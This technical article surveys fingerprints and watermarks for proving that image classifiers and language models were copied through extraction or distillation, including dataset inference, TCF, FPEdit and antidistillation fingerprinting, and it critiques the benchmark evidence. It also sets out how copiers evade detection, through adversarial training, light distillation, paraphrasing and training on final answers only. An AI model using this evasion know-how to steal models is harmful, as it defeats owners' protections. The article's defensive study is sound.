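Dataset inference, which Maini and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies on the owner having private training data rather than on adversarial examples. A model's decision boundary is usually a little further from pictures it was trained on than from similar pictures it wasn't. If a suspect model's boundary is unusually far from the owner's private pictures, the suspect may have learned from them, either directly or by copying a model that did.

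In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2023) explain how an owner with only query access can estimate a picture's distance from the suspect model's decision boundary. The owner moves the picture step by step in a random direction until the suspect's answer changes, then repeats this in other directions. The owner does this for both private and public pictures. A small model trained on the source turns the distances into scores, and a statistical test compares the scores of the two groups. Measuring 100 pictures can take 30,000 queries, whereas a conferrable fingerprint needs 100.

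The original argument for the method uses a linear classifier with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has a useful part, $x_1 = yu$, and a noisy part $x_2$ of $D$ random numbers with variance $\sigma^2$. After training on $m$ examples, the weights are

$$w_1 = m u, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y_i\, x_{2,i}.$$

The margin $y f(x)$ measures how firmly the classifier gives the right answer. For a new example, the noisy part adds nothing to the margin on average, because it is unrelated to the noise in $w_2$. For a training example, $w_2$ contains that example's own noise, which adds $\lVert x_2 \rVert^2$, or $D\sigma^2$ on average. An owner can therefore look for a difference of $D\sigma^2$ between the average margins of private and public examples, and set the threshold halfway between them.

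The difficulty is that individual margins vary a great deal, so the owner has to average over many examples to see the difference. If the owner reveals $k$ private examples, Szyller and colleagues calculate the probability of accusing an independent model as

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{kD}}{2\sqrt{2m}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 50,000 training examples and $D = 10$, the owner would wrongly accuse about 49% of independent models after revealing ten examples, 31% after revealing 10,000, and 13% after revealing all of them. Revealing that much would defeat the purpose of keeping the data private.

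More noise would help the owner, since the trace grows with $D$, but it also makes the classifier much less accurate when the useful signal is weak. In one case worked out by Szyller and colleagues, accuracy is 99.92% with $D = 10$ and at most 62.41% with $D = 1{,}000$. These figures apply to a special family of linear models, so they are a reason for caution about the original proof but not an estimate of the error rate for image classifiers.

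For deep networks, Szyller and colleagues prove that two models with the same structure, trained on different data from the same distribution, can be expected to have similar margins. This holds no matter how many private pictures the owner reveals. The proof relies on a type of bound that is often very loose for large networks, so the experiments are more persuasive than the proof.

Szyller and colleagues found a flaw in the earlier tests. The owner's private data had been the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and the public data the 10,000 test pictures. The independent model had been trained on those same 10,000 pictures, so its decision boundary was further from them than an ordinary independent model's would be. This made it especially easy to distinguish from a stolen model. When they used an independent model trained on separate data from the same distribution, dataset inference wrongly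 identified it as stolen with high confidence.

*MOVE* (2022) reports the same problem. In its experiments, a VGG and a ResNet each trained on half the usual number of CIFAR-10 images, and in every case tested, dataset inference wrongly concluded that each had been stolen from the other.

An honest developer whose data resembles the owner's therefore risks being falsely accused of copying under this method. Conferrable examples have a milder version of this problem. Dataset inference has less protection against it, because it tests for signs of particular data, and similar data can produce the same signs.

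Dataset inference can also miss real theft. Szyller and colleagues gave the thief the owner's entire training set, which should leave the strongest possible trace, but dataset inference failed to identify the model that the thief trained adversarially. The accuracy loss of 6 to 13 points mentioned earlier comes from this experiment. Adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from pictures in general, which probably hides the extra distance around the private ones.

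Adversarial training therefore works against two quite different signals. It also works when the attacker has exactly the owner's data, so the attacker gains nothing here by looking for different pictures. The owner's main protection is the loss of accuracy, which would deter some attackers but not one who could sell a cheaper and slightly worse service.

### How far to put a picture from the boundary

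Adversarial examples have remained popular as fingerprints, partly because the owner can check them with few queries. Yang and colleagues designed AnaFP to calculate how far each example should be from the decision boundary to balance robustness and uniqueness.

The owner starts with a training picture $x$ that the source classifies very confidently, and finds the smallest alteration $\delta^*$ that changes its answer. This brings the picture just to the boundary. The owner then makes the alteration larger by a stretch factor $\tau$, so the fingerprint picture is $x + \tau\delta^*$. Yang and colleagues derive limits for this factor:

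$$1 + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c_g\,\lVert\delta^*\rVert} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m_{\min}}{2\,L\,\lVert\delta^*\rVert}.$$

The lower limit protects the fingerprint in copies. Here $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ is the most that copying changes any logit, and $c_g$ is how quickly the source's preference for one class over the other changes near the boundary. Copying could lower the recorded class's logit by $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ and raise its competitor's by the same amount, so the picture has to be far enough past the boundary for the recorded class to lead by at least $2\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$.

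The upper limit protects honest developers. For the original picture, an independent model's logit for the correct class is at least $m_{\min}$ higher than for any other class, and $L$ limits how quickly its logits can change as the picture changes. If the change to the picture is smaller than the upper limit, the model still gives the correct answer and doesn't match the fingerprint.

Suppose $\lVert\delta^*\rVert$ is 0.5, $c_g$ is 8, $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ is 0.5, $m_{\min}$ is 6 and $L$ is 3. The lower limit is then 1.25 and the upper limit is 2, so the owner could choose a factor of 1.6. If copying changed the logits by up to 3 instead of 0.5, the lower limit would rise to 2.5, which is above the upper limit, and the owner would have to discard the picture because no factor would satisfy both.

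This helps explain why fingerprints are less likely to survive extraction than fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually changes the logits only a little, but a surrogate trained from scratch can have quite different logits even where it gives the same answer, so there may be no value between the two limits. The lower limit is stricter than necessary for such a surrogate, because adding the same amount to every logit would increase $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ without changing any answer.

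The owner estimates these quantities from practice models, but using the most extreme values would rule out too many pictures. Yang and colleagues therefore ignore a chosen share of the models with the most extreme values. They then try a range of stretch factors for each picture, because the change in the logits depends on how far the picture has moved. The relaxed limits still offer guidance but no longer provide a guarantee.

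The result also depends on which copies the owner puts in the practice set. If they are all lightly modified versions of the source, the estimate of $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ will be too small for a surrogate trained from scratch. Yang and colleagues report that AnaFP consistently outperformed earlier designs under several kinds of modification. Their attacker starts from the stolen model, so the rival's attack is a harder case.

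### Cheaper practice models

The computation needed to train practice models limits most of these designs. *LiteGuard* proposes two ways to train fewer of them. One is to save snapshots of each practice model during training and use these as additional models. This requires no extra training because each model passes through those stages anyway.

The other concerns how the owner judges a suspect's answers. Some methods train a single verifier, a small model that takes the answers to all the fingerprint inputs together and classifies the suspect as a copy or not. With few practice models, this verifier can learn accidental patterns that hold only for them. *LiteGuard* gives each input its own much simpler verifier, which has less capacity to learn such patterns.

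In tests on five tasks, *LiteGuard* outperformed the earlier methods it was compared with and needed less computation. But snapshots can't fully replace separate models. Ten snapshots from one training run share the same starting weights and data, so they probably share many weaknesses, and an owner could still underestimate how much independent models vary. An owner worried about data mismatch would also learn little about surrogates trained on other images from ten snapshots of one trained on CIFAR-10.

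### A simple baseline

*Queries, Representation & Detection* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) compared published fingerprints with a very simple one and found that most were no better at detecting copies. The simple fingerprint is a set of ordinary pictures that the source misclassifies. The owner checks how often the suspect gives the same wrong answers, and doesn't need to alter any pixels or train any practice models.

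A comparison like this is only fair if every method has the same limit on its false positive rate. Otherwise, an owner could make any fingerprint look better at catching copies by lowering its threshold. If two methods may each wrongly flag at most 5% of independently trained models, the better method is the one that catches more copies.

A model's ordinary mistakes on unaltered pictures are well suited to detecting extraction, because they can pass directly into the attacker's training labels. SAC-w also uses such mistakes. Adversarial training may be less effective against this kind of fingerprint, since it trains the copy to ignore small changes to a picture, and these pictures have none. The owner would still have to find mistakes that independent models don't make, and an attacker with correct labels could train many of them away.

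## Distilled language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To copy a model, called the teacher, a rival sends it prompts and trains another model, the student, to write similar replies. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's claim, reported by the news site Axios in January 2025, that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used the output of OpenAI's models inappropriately. The paper adds that companies lack statistically sound ways to support such claims.

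Text is harder to compare than class labels because two copies of one model can word the same answer differently, and a single model may vary its wording if it generates text partly at random. An owner can still compare models by asking questions with only a few possible answers, or by measuring slight preferences in word choice over thousands of words.

A rival will also normally use a pre-trained model as the student, often one that a third company has published, because training a large language model from random weights is very expensive.

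### A student with two origins

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot. A rival downloads Llama-2, a model published by Meta, and trains it on the chatbot's replies. The resulting model has slightly altered Llama-2 weights and some of the chatbot's behaviour. A test that traced it to Llama-2 would be correct but useless to the company. If the company had also built its chatbot on Llama-2, a test that traced the rival's model to the chatbot could mislead, because the match might come from Llama-2 rather than from training on the chatbot's replies.

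Most tests of language-model fingerprints look for inherited weights. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* tests a method called TCF on 16 models derived from Mistral-7B, a public model. One model's name suggests that a much larger Llama model produced its training data. This derived model gave the recorded answer to 45% of Mistral's fingerprint questions, while none of the six independent models with listed scores exceeded 20%. TCF therefore correctly traced the model to Mistral, but this would not have helped the Llama model's owner.

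Comparing the student's score before and after distillation can help separate the origins, because it shows whether the training changed the score. Testing other students that began from the same model but learned from a different teacher then shows whether the change is specific to this teacher.

A student's abilities also come from two sources. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared six extraction attacks, using a Llama model with 70 billion weights as the teacher and one with 8 billion as the student. The simplest attack, SeqKD, trains the student directly on the teacher's replies. Averaged over six tests, the student's accuracy was 60.7% after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundred times as many replies barely changed its accuracy, the student probably had most of this ability before it saw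 any of them.

The accuracy condition for removal is weaker for language models. Unlike an image surrogate trained from random weights, a student language model can be accurate even if it learned almost nothing from its teacher, in which case there is little reason to expect a fingerprint. How much the student improved through distillation is a more useful measure.

### Pushing the teacher to an unlikely answer

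TCF is a text version of an adversarial example. The owner takes a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and computes the probability the teacher assigns to each of the four answer letters. The owner then picks a low-probability letter, called the target, and searches for 20 tokens of extra text that make the teacher answer with it. The search tries many replacement tokens and keeps those that raise the target's probability, so the extra text is usually gibberish.

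If $q(t \mid p)$ is the probability that the teacher answers prompt $p$ with the target $t$, its log-odds are

$$L(p,t) = \log\frac{q(t \mid p)}{1-q(t \mid p)}.$$

The method scores each question by a margin,

$$\Gamma = \min\{L(p_{\text{altered}}, t),\; -L(p_{\text{plain}}, t)\},$$

which is large only if the target is unlikely for the plain question and likely for the altered one. Suppose the teacher gives "C" a 4% probability at first and 95% after the owner adds the extra text. The two terms are then 2.94 and 3.18, so the margin is 2.94.

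The margin determines how much a copy can differ from the teacher and still give the target. If copying lowers the log-odds for the altered question by at most $\epsilon_D$, the copy chooses the target with probability at least $\sigma(\Gamma - \epsilon_D)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. For an independent model, let $\epsilon_I$ be the most by which its log-odds for the altered question exceed the teacher's for the plain one. Its probability of choosing the target is then at most $\sigma(-\Gamma + \epsilon_I)$. The copy's lower limit is above the independent model's upper limit whenever

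$$2\Gamma > \epsilon_D + \epsilon_I.$$

For a small Qwen model, values of 2.97 for $\epsilon_D$ and 3.98 for $\epsilon_I$ covered 90% of the measured cases. A margin above 3.48, where the teacher chooses the target about 97% of the time, would satisfy the condition. However, the copies used to measure $\epsilon_D$ had kept the teacher's weights, and a student that started from another company's model could easily lose more of the margin. The owner can't keep increasing the margin to compensate, because the altered questions with the largest margins also pushed independent models towards the target more often. Image fingerprints have the same conflict between robustness and uniqueness.

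The finished TCF fingerprint has 20 questions. The owner adds an instruction to reply with a single letter and counts how often the suspect model gives the target answer. Any reply that isn't a clear letter counts as a miss. On models that inherited the teacher's weights, TCF had an average AUC of 0.99 across four teachers. Making the fingerprint requires no practice models, but each question takes about 20 minutes of computing.

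### Distilling Mistral into Llama-2

To test whether TCF survives extraction, the researchers sent ordinary multiple-choice questions to Mistral-7B and trained Llama-2-7B on 2,472 of its single-letter answers. They also tested three older fingerprints. TRAP adds text to a prompt to make a model output a chosen random string, and ProFLingo finds prompts that produce a particular wrong answer, such as that the sun rises in the north. ZeroPrint measures how a model's replies change when the owner rewords a prompt slightly.

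| | Llama-2 before | Llama-2 after |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53% | 69% |
| Agreement with Mistral | 49% | 68% |
| TCF, AUC | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| TRAP, AUC | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ProFLingo, AUC | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| ZeroPrint, AUC | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The student learned a lot from its teacher, closing 16 points of the 26-point gap between its original accuracy and Mistral's 79%. The fingerprint rows show AUCs against independent models, not match rates. The main tests on Mistral used eight independent models, so a student that outscored seven of them would get an AUC of 0.88.

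That would be weak evidence by itself, because a ninth independent model would rank first or second two times in nine by chance, ignoring ties. The rise from 0.31 is better evidence because both scores come from the same starting model, so Llama-2's own peculiarities can't explain the increase.

The training may have raised the score without passing on anything specific to Mistral, though. Before distillation, Llama-2 may often fail to reply with a clear letter, and training on 2,472 single letters should correct that. A model that picked letters at random would give the target on 5 of the 20 questions on average, while the six independent models with listed scores gave it on 2 to 4. A student could therefore score higher than most of them just by learning to answer with a letter. Distilling Llama-2 from another teacher on the same questions would show how much of the rise comes from learning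 the format, but the paper includes no such control.

A second, smaller distillation run between the same two models also ended with an AUC of 0.88. The researchers saved the student at several points during this run and concluded that the fingerprint grows stronger as the student learns the teacher's ordinary behaviour. Their results support this only loosely, because students with the same level of agreement had very different AUCs. At the first saved point, the student agreed with Mistral on 68% of ordinary questions and had an AUC of 0.31, while the student in the main run had the same agreement and an AUC of 0.88.

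The older fingerprints failed for different reasons. TRAP was designed to recognise one exact model, and it scored zero even on 15 of the 16 models that had inherited Mistral's weights. Its AUC of 0.50 comes from tied scores of zero, so it is not evidence about the effect of distillation. ProFLingo had a perfect AUC on 13 of those 16 models but did not recognise the distilled student, much as IPGuard recognised modified image classifiers but not retrained ones.

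The training questions were also very similar to the fingerprint questions, since both used the style of MMLU and asked for a single letter. The student never saw the extra text that turns a question into a fingerprint. The paper doesn't state whether the 2,472 training questions included the plain versions of the 20 fingerprint questions, which cover chemistry, engineering, health and physics. If they did, the student would have learned Mistral's usual answers to them, which are never the targets, so the overlap would not have taught it the fingerprint. But the result comes from an attacker who asked the same kind of question that the owner later used, and a rival that distilled a customer-service chatbot would probably ask no exam questions.

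### Secret triggers

An owner can plant a signal in a model by modifying it. Some papers on language models also call this a fingerprint, although it is more like a watermark. *FPEdit* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) plants ten secret pairs of phrases, each a trigger and a response. For example, the model might answer "MICROSOFT" when given only the trigger "MODEL OWNER". The triggers resemble ordinary short queries, so a filter for strange text is less likely to block them.

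To plant a pair, they change a few of the model's weight matrices. If $W$ is one of these matrices, $k$ is the model's internal representation of the trigger and $v$ is the internal output that leads to the chosen answer, they look for a small change $\Delta$ such that

$$(W+\Delta)\,k \approx v \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta K_0 \approx 0.$$

The columns of $K_0$ represent ordinary text, and other researchers have estimated them from 100,000 Wikipedia samples. The second condition keeps the model's behaviour on such text almost unchanged.

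This works well against someone who takes the weights. Wang and colleagues report that 94% to 100% of the pairs survived fine-tuning on three public datasets. The fine-tuned models started with the edited matrices, and little in the training would have undone the edits.

The same design makes the pairs very unlikely to survive distillation into a different starting model. As with memorised triggers in image classifiers, the teacher's replies to ordinary prompts contain almost no trace of the planted behaviour. The student could learn a pair only if the rival's prompts included the trigger, which the owner keeps secret. Even then, the pair might appear once among 50,000 other examples.

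The owner could use triggers that people type more often, but then ordinary customers would also see the planted answers.

### Traces in ordinary answers

The alternative is to put a weak signal in every reply. Xu and colleagues build on a text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Before the model writes each token, a secret key and the last two tokens determine which half of the vocabulary is "green" and which half is "red". The original watermark raises the chance of every green token by the same factor. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student trained on watermarked text learns a weaker preference for green tokens.

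Antidistillation fingerprinting, as Xu and colleagues call their version, concentrates on the tokens that are most likely to affect a student. The owner doesn't know which student a rival will use, so a small proxy model stands in for it. For each possible next token $t$, the owner wants to know whether training the proxy on that token would make it favour green tokens more. Calculating this exactly would take a separate computation for every token in the vocabulary. Xu and colleagues simplify it by assuming that training affects the scores of different tokens separately and to the same degree, which is exactly true if only the proxy's last layer learns. The result is

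$$\Delta_t = q_t\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t \text{ is green}] - G\big),$$

where $q_t$ is the proxy's probability for the token and $G$ is its total probability for all green tokens.

Suppose the teacher is about to finish the phrase "so the", and the proxy considers three words possible:

| Next word | Probability | List | $\Delta_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| total | 0.60 | Red | −0.24 |
| sum | 0.30 | Green | 0.18 |
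| number | 0.10 | Green | 0.06 |

The owner multiplies these values by a strength $\lambda$ and adds them to the teacher's scores. If the teacher has the same probabilities as the proxy and $\lambda$ is 10, the chance of a green word rises from 40% to about 97%. The score of an absurd green word such as "banana" barely changes, because its probability is close to zero, whereas the original watermark would raise it as much as the score of "sum". When only one continuation is plausible, such as the 4 after "2 + 2 =", the values are all near zero and the teacher's output stays the same. The watermark therefore mainly affects choices between acceptable wordings.

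To test a student, the owner gives it many passages that end in different pairs of tokens and measures how often it continues with a green one. A model that has never learned from the marked text should do so half the time. If the average over $n$ passages is $g$, the probability of an excess this large arising by chance is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}.$$

With 10,000 passages, an average of 51.5% gives $p = 0.01$. With 1,000 passages, the student would need 54.8%.

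This test also deals with the problem of two origins. The key is random, so Llama-2 should not favour the company's green tokens, even if its other behaviour closely resembles the chatbot's. A low $p$ is therefore evidence that a preference for them came from the teacher's text, not the starting model. It doesn't show how the developer got that text, which might have come from web pages where customers had posted the chatbot's replies.

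Xu and colleagues trained students on a teacher's solutions to 7,473 school maths problems. In the hardest case they tried, the student came from a different family than the proxy, and the owner could see only the student's replies. They compared 100 students trained on marked text with 100 trained on unmarked text. At a threshold that produced no false accusations, their method detected 55% of the marked students, compared with 24% for the original watermark. With only 100 unmarked students tested, the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 3%.

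This lowers the quality of the owner's service. At the strength used in that comparison, the teacher solved 67% of the maths problems, compared with about 80% at a weaker setting. Few companies would accept this for ordinary customers, and Xu and colleagues suggest marking only the replies to requests that look like extraction. The student might then learn from a mixture of marked and unmarked replies, and they found that the signal weakens as the share of marked replies falls.

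Selective marking also depends on recognising the attacker. Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries. Two flagged every batch from QEDKS, an attack that produces queries from templates and follow-up questions. But none flagged more than 5% of the batches from SeqKD, which drew its queries from a pool of mostly ordinary users' prompts. An attacker could therefore collect unmarked replies by asking normal questions.

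### The same signals in other hands

Liu and colleagues also used three of their six attacks, SeqKD, QEDKS and SODA, to test whether planted signals reach students. SODA trains the student to prefer the teacher's replies to a student's own. Each attack made 1,000 queries, with a Qwen model of 72 billion weights as the teacher and one of 7 billion as the student.

For each attack, they trained one student on marked replies and another on unmarked replies to the same queries. They tested antidistillation fingerprinting, Radioactivity (the watermark of Sander and colleagues), and GINSEW, which hides a regular wave in the teacher's word probabilities. The table gives each detector's score for the unmarked student, then the marked one.

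| Signal and measure | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antidistillation, $-\log_{10} p$ (higher is stronger) | 0 → 0 | 0.037 → 0.054 | 0 → 0 |
| GINSEW, signal-to-noise ratio × 10²⁰ (higher is stronger) | 1.40 → 2.04 | 0.06 → 1.49 | 2.80 → 0.75 |
| Radioactivity, $p$ (lower is stronger) | 0.355 → 0.324 | 0.000000026 → 0.000000025 | 0.028 → 0.177 |

Antidistillation fingerprinting left no usable signal. Its best score, 0.054, corresponds to a $p$ of 0.88. Liu and colleagues consider the QEDKS result GINSEW's clearest success, but the marked student still scored lower there than the unmarked SODA student. The GINSEW ratios are also all so close to zero that their order probably means nothing.

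The Radioactivity result under QEDKS is more worrying. The student trained on unmarked replies had a $p$ of about one in 40 million, which an owner would take as overwhelming proof of copying. One possible cause is repetition. If a student keeps using a phrase that happens to contain green tokens, a test that treats each use as separate evidence will give a $p$ that is far too small. Xu and colleagues guard against this by allowing each pair of preceding tokens only once. Whatever the cause, an owner needs to run the detector on students that didn't learn from marked text before trusting its $p$.

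Liu and colleagues also tested DuFFin, a method that plants nothing in the model. It measures the share of 508 multiple-choice questions to which the suspect and the teacher give the same answer.

| Model | Agreement with the teacher |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, the students' starting model | 27.8% |
| SeqKD student | 25.2% |
| SODA student | 25.4% |
| QEDKS student | 46.7% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% |
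| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 70.5% |

The QEDKS student agreed with the teacher much more than its starting model did, so training on the teacher's replies had clearly changed its answers. But two of the four models that Liu and colleagues used as unrelated controls agreed with the teacher even more. The SeqKD and SODA students scored slightly below their starting model, a difference small enough to be chance. Across all student-control pairs, the AUC was 0.17, much worse than guessing.

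The choice of controls explains part of this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct comes from the same company and generation of models as the teacher. It learned nothing from the teacher in this experiment, but the two probably shared much of their training, so "unrelated" overstates the difference between them. Agreement on exam questions also rises with ability, since two models that are both right give the same answer. DuFFin may therefore have measured shared origins and ability more than distillation.

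### Why the results conflict

Xu and colleagues detected more than half of their marked student models in a hard case, while Liu and colleagues detected none with the same method at the same nominal strength. The two groups used such different amounts of training that this alone could explain the gap. Both trained with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights fixed and adds a small set of new ones, with the number set by the rank.

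| | Xu and colleagues | SeqKD | QEDKS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 7,473 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes through the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| LoRA rank | 128 | 16 | 16 |
| Learning rate | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0002 |
| Updates, approximately | 930 | 31 | 125 |

The learning rate multiplied by the number of updates is a crude measure of how far training can move a model. By this measure, the student models of Xu and colleagues could move about 150 times as far as the SeqKD student and about four times as far as the QEDKS student. SODA started from the SeqKD student and trained it with an even lower learning rate.

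The SeqKD student hardly imitated its teacher. Liu and colleagues measured how similar the two models' replies were, on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0. The SeqKD student trained on unmarked replies scored −0.02, compared with 0.04 for SODA and 0.14 for QEDKS. SeqKD had scored 0.34 in the other experiments, which used Llama models. Because the SeqKD and SODA students learned so little from the teacher, their results are weak evidence about what a student would inherit from a more thorough extraction. They do show that a light attack leaves no trace, which is still a problem for the owner if the resulting student is good enough to sell.

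The green lists are also hard for the student to learn because the key assigns an unrelated list to each pair of preceding tokens. A preference learned after "so the" does not help the student predict which tokens are preferred after "and the". Solutions to maths problems make the preferences easier to learn because they repeat the same short phrases thousands of times. In the benchmark, the student was trained on 1,000 replies, mostly to general chat prompts, and tested on different prompts. Many of the pairs in the test may have appeared in its training data only once or twice, or not at all.

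Liu and colleagues may also have planted a weaker signal than they intended. The sampling rule that Xu and colleagues give divides the teacher's own preferences by the temperature, which controls how random the replies are. As the temperature approaches zero, those preferences outweigh any push towards green tokens, and the benchmark's default temperature is zero. However, Xu and colleagues still found a signal at temperature zero in their tests on computer code, so their software must apply the push differently from the printed rule. Running the detector on the teacher's marked replies would show whether they carried a signal for the students to learn, but Liu and colleagues report scores only for the students.

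Their tests of rewriting have the same gap. An attacker can paraphrase the teacher's replies, or translate them into French and back, before training the student on them. In the benchmark, Radioactivity's $p$ rose from 0.31 to 0.53 after paraphrasing and to 0.80 after translation. But a $p$ of 0.31 was already no evidence of copying, so there was almost no signal to remove. Rewriting did lower the student's accuracy for this watermark, by about ten points with translation and two with paraphrasing. As Liu and colleagues note, Pan and colleagues had already measured both the inherited signal and the student's knowledge in a 2025 study of watermark removal.

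### What the rival asks about

Lukas and colleagues found that an image classifier's fingerprint was harder to remove when the attacker's pictures differed from the owner's. That finding may not carry over to language models, where distilling on different data can remove the fingerprint altogether. A classifier's answer to even an odd picture reveals something about the boundaries between its classes, but a chatbot's replies about holiday bookings may reveal very little about how it answers chemistry questions. The student also has its own way of answering chemistry questions from pre-training, and nothing in the holiday replies trains it to answer them differently.

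Xu and colleagues have the most direct evidence that coverage matters. They tested the same student models on the exact replies used in training and on new replies from the teacher to the same prompts. The signal was much stronger on the training replies. A change of subject should weaken it more than this change of wording did, although they did not test one.

An attacker can also discard the part of a reply that carries the signal. Model Leeching, another attack in the benchmark, trains the student only on the final answer from each reply. With 1,000 queries, its student was as accurate as the SeqKD student, at about 61%, but its replies resembled the teacher's far less, scoring 0.07 instead of 0.34. Training only on final answers should remove a signal hidden in the choice of words, but it wouldn't necessarily remove one like TCF, whose student learned from only single letters. Liu and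 colleagues didn't include Model Leeching in their tests of planted signals.

An owner therefore has to guess what a rival will ask, which is easier when the rival sells something specific. To copy a chatbot's skill at maths, a rival has to collect its answers to maths problems, so the owner could build the fingerprint from similar problems. The choice is harder for the owner of a general chatbot, because a rival may have copied only one of its many uses. Spreading the questions over many subjects would cover more uses but leave fewer questions on each. In a fingerprint of 20 questions, perhaps only one or two would concern the behaviour that the student learned.

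None of these experiments varied only the subject of the prompts. TCF would suit such a test because the owner's questions are fixed in advance. A researcher could distil Mistral into two Llama-2 students, the first using 2,472 exam questions and the second using 2,472 customer-service conversations, and train a third student on another teacher's answers to the exam questions. If only the first student gave the target letters unusually often, the fingerprint would be specific to Mistral and would depend on what the rival had asked.
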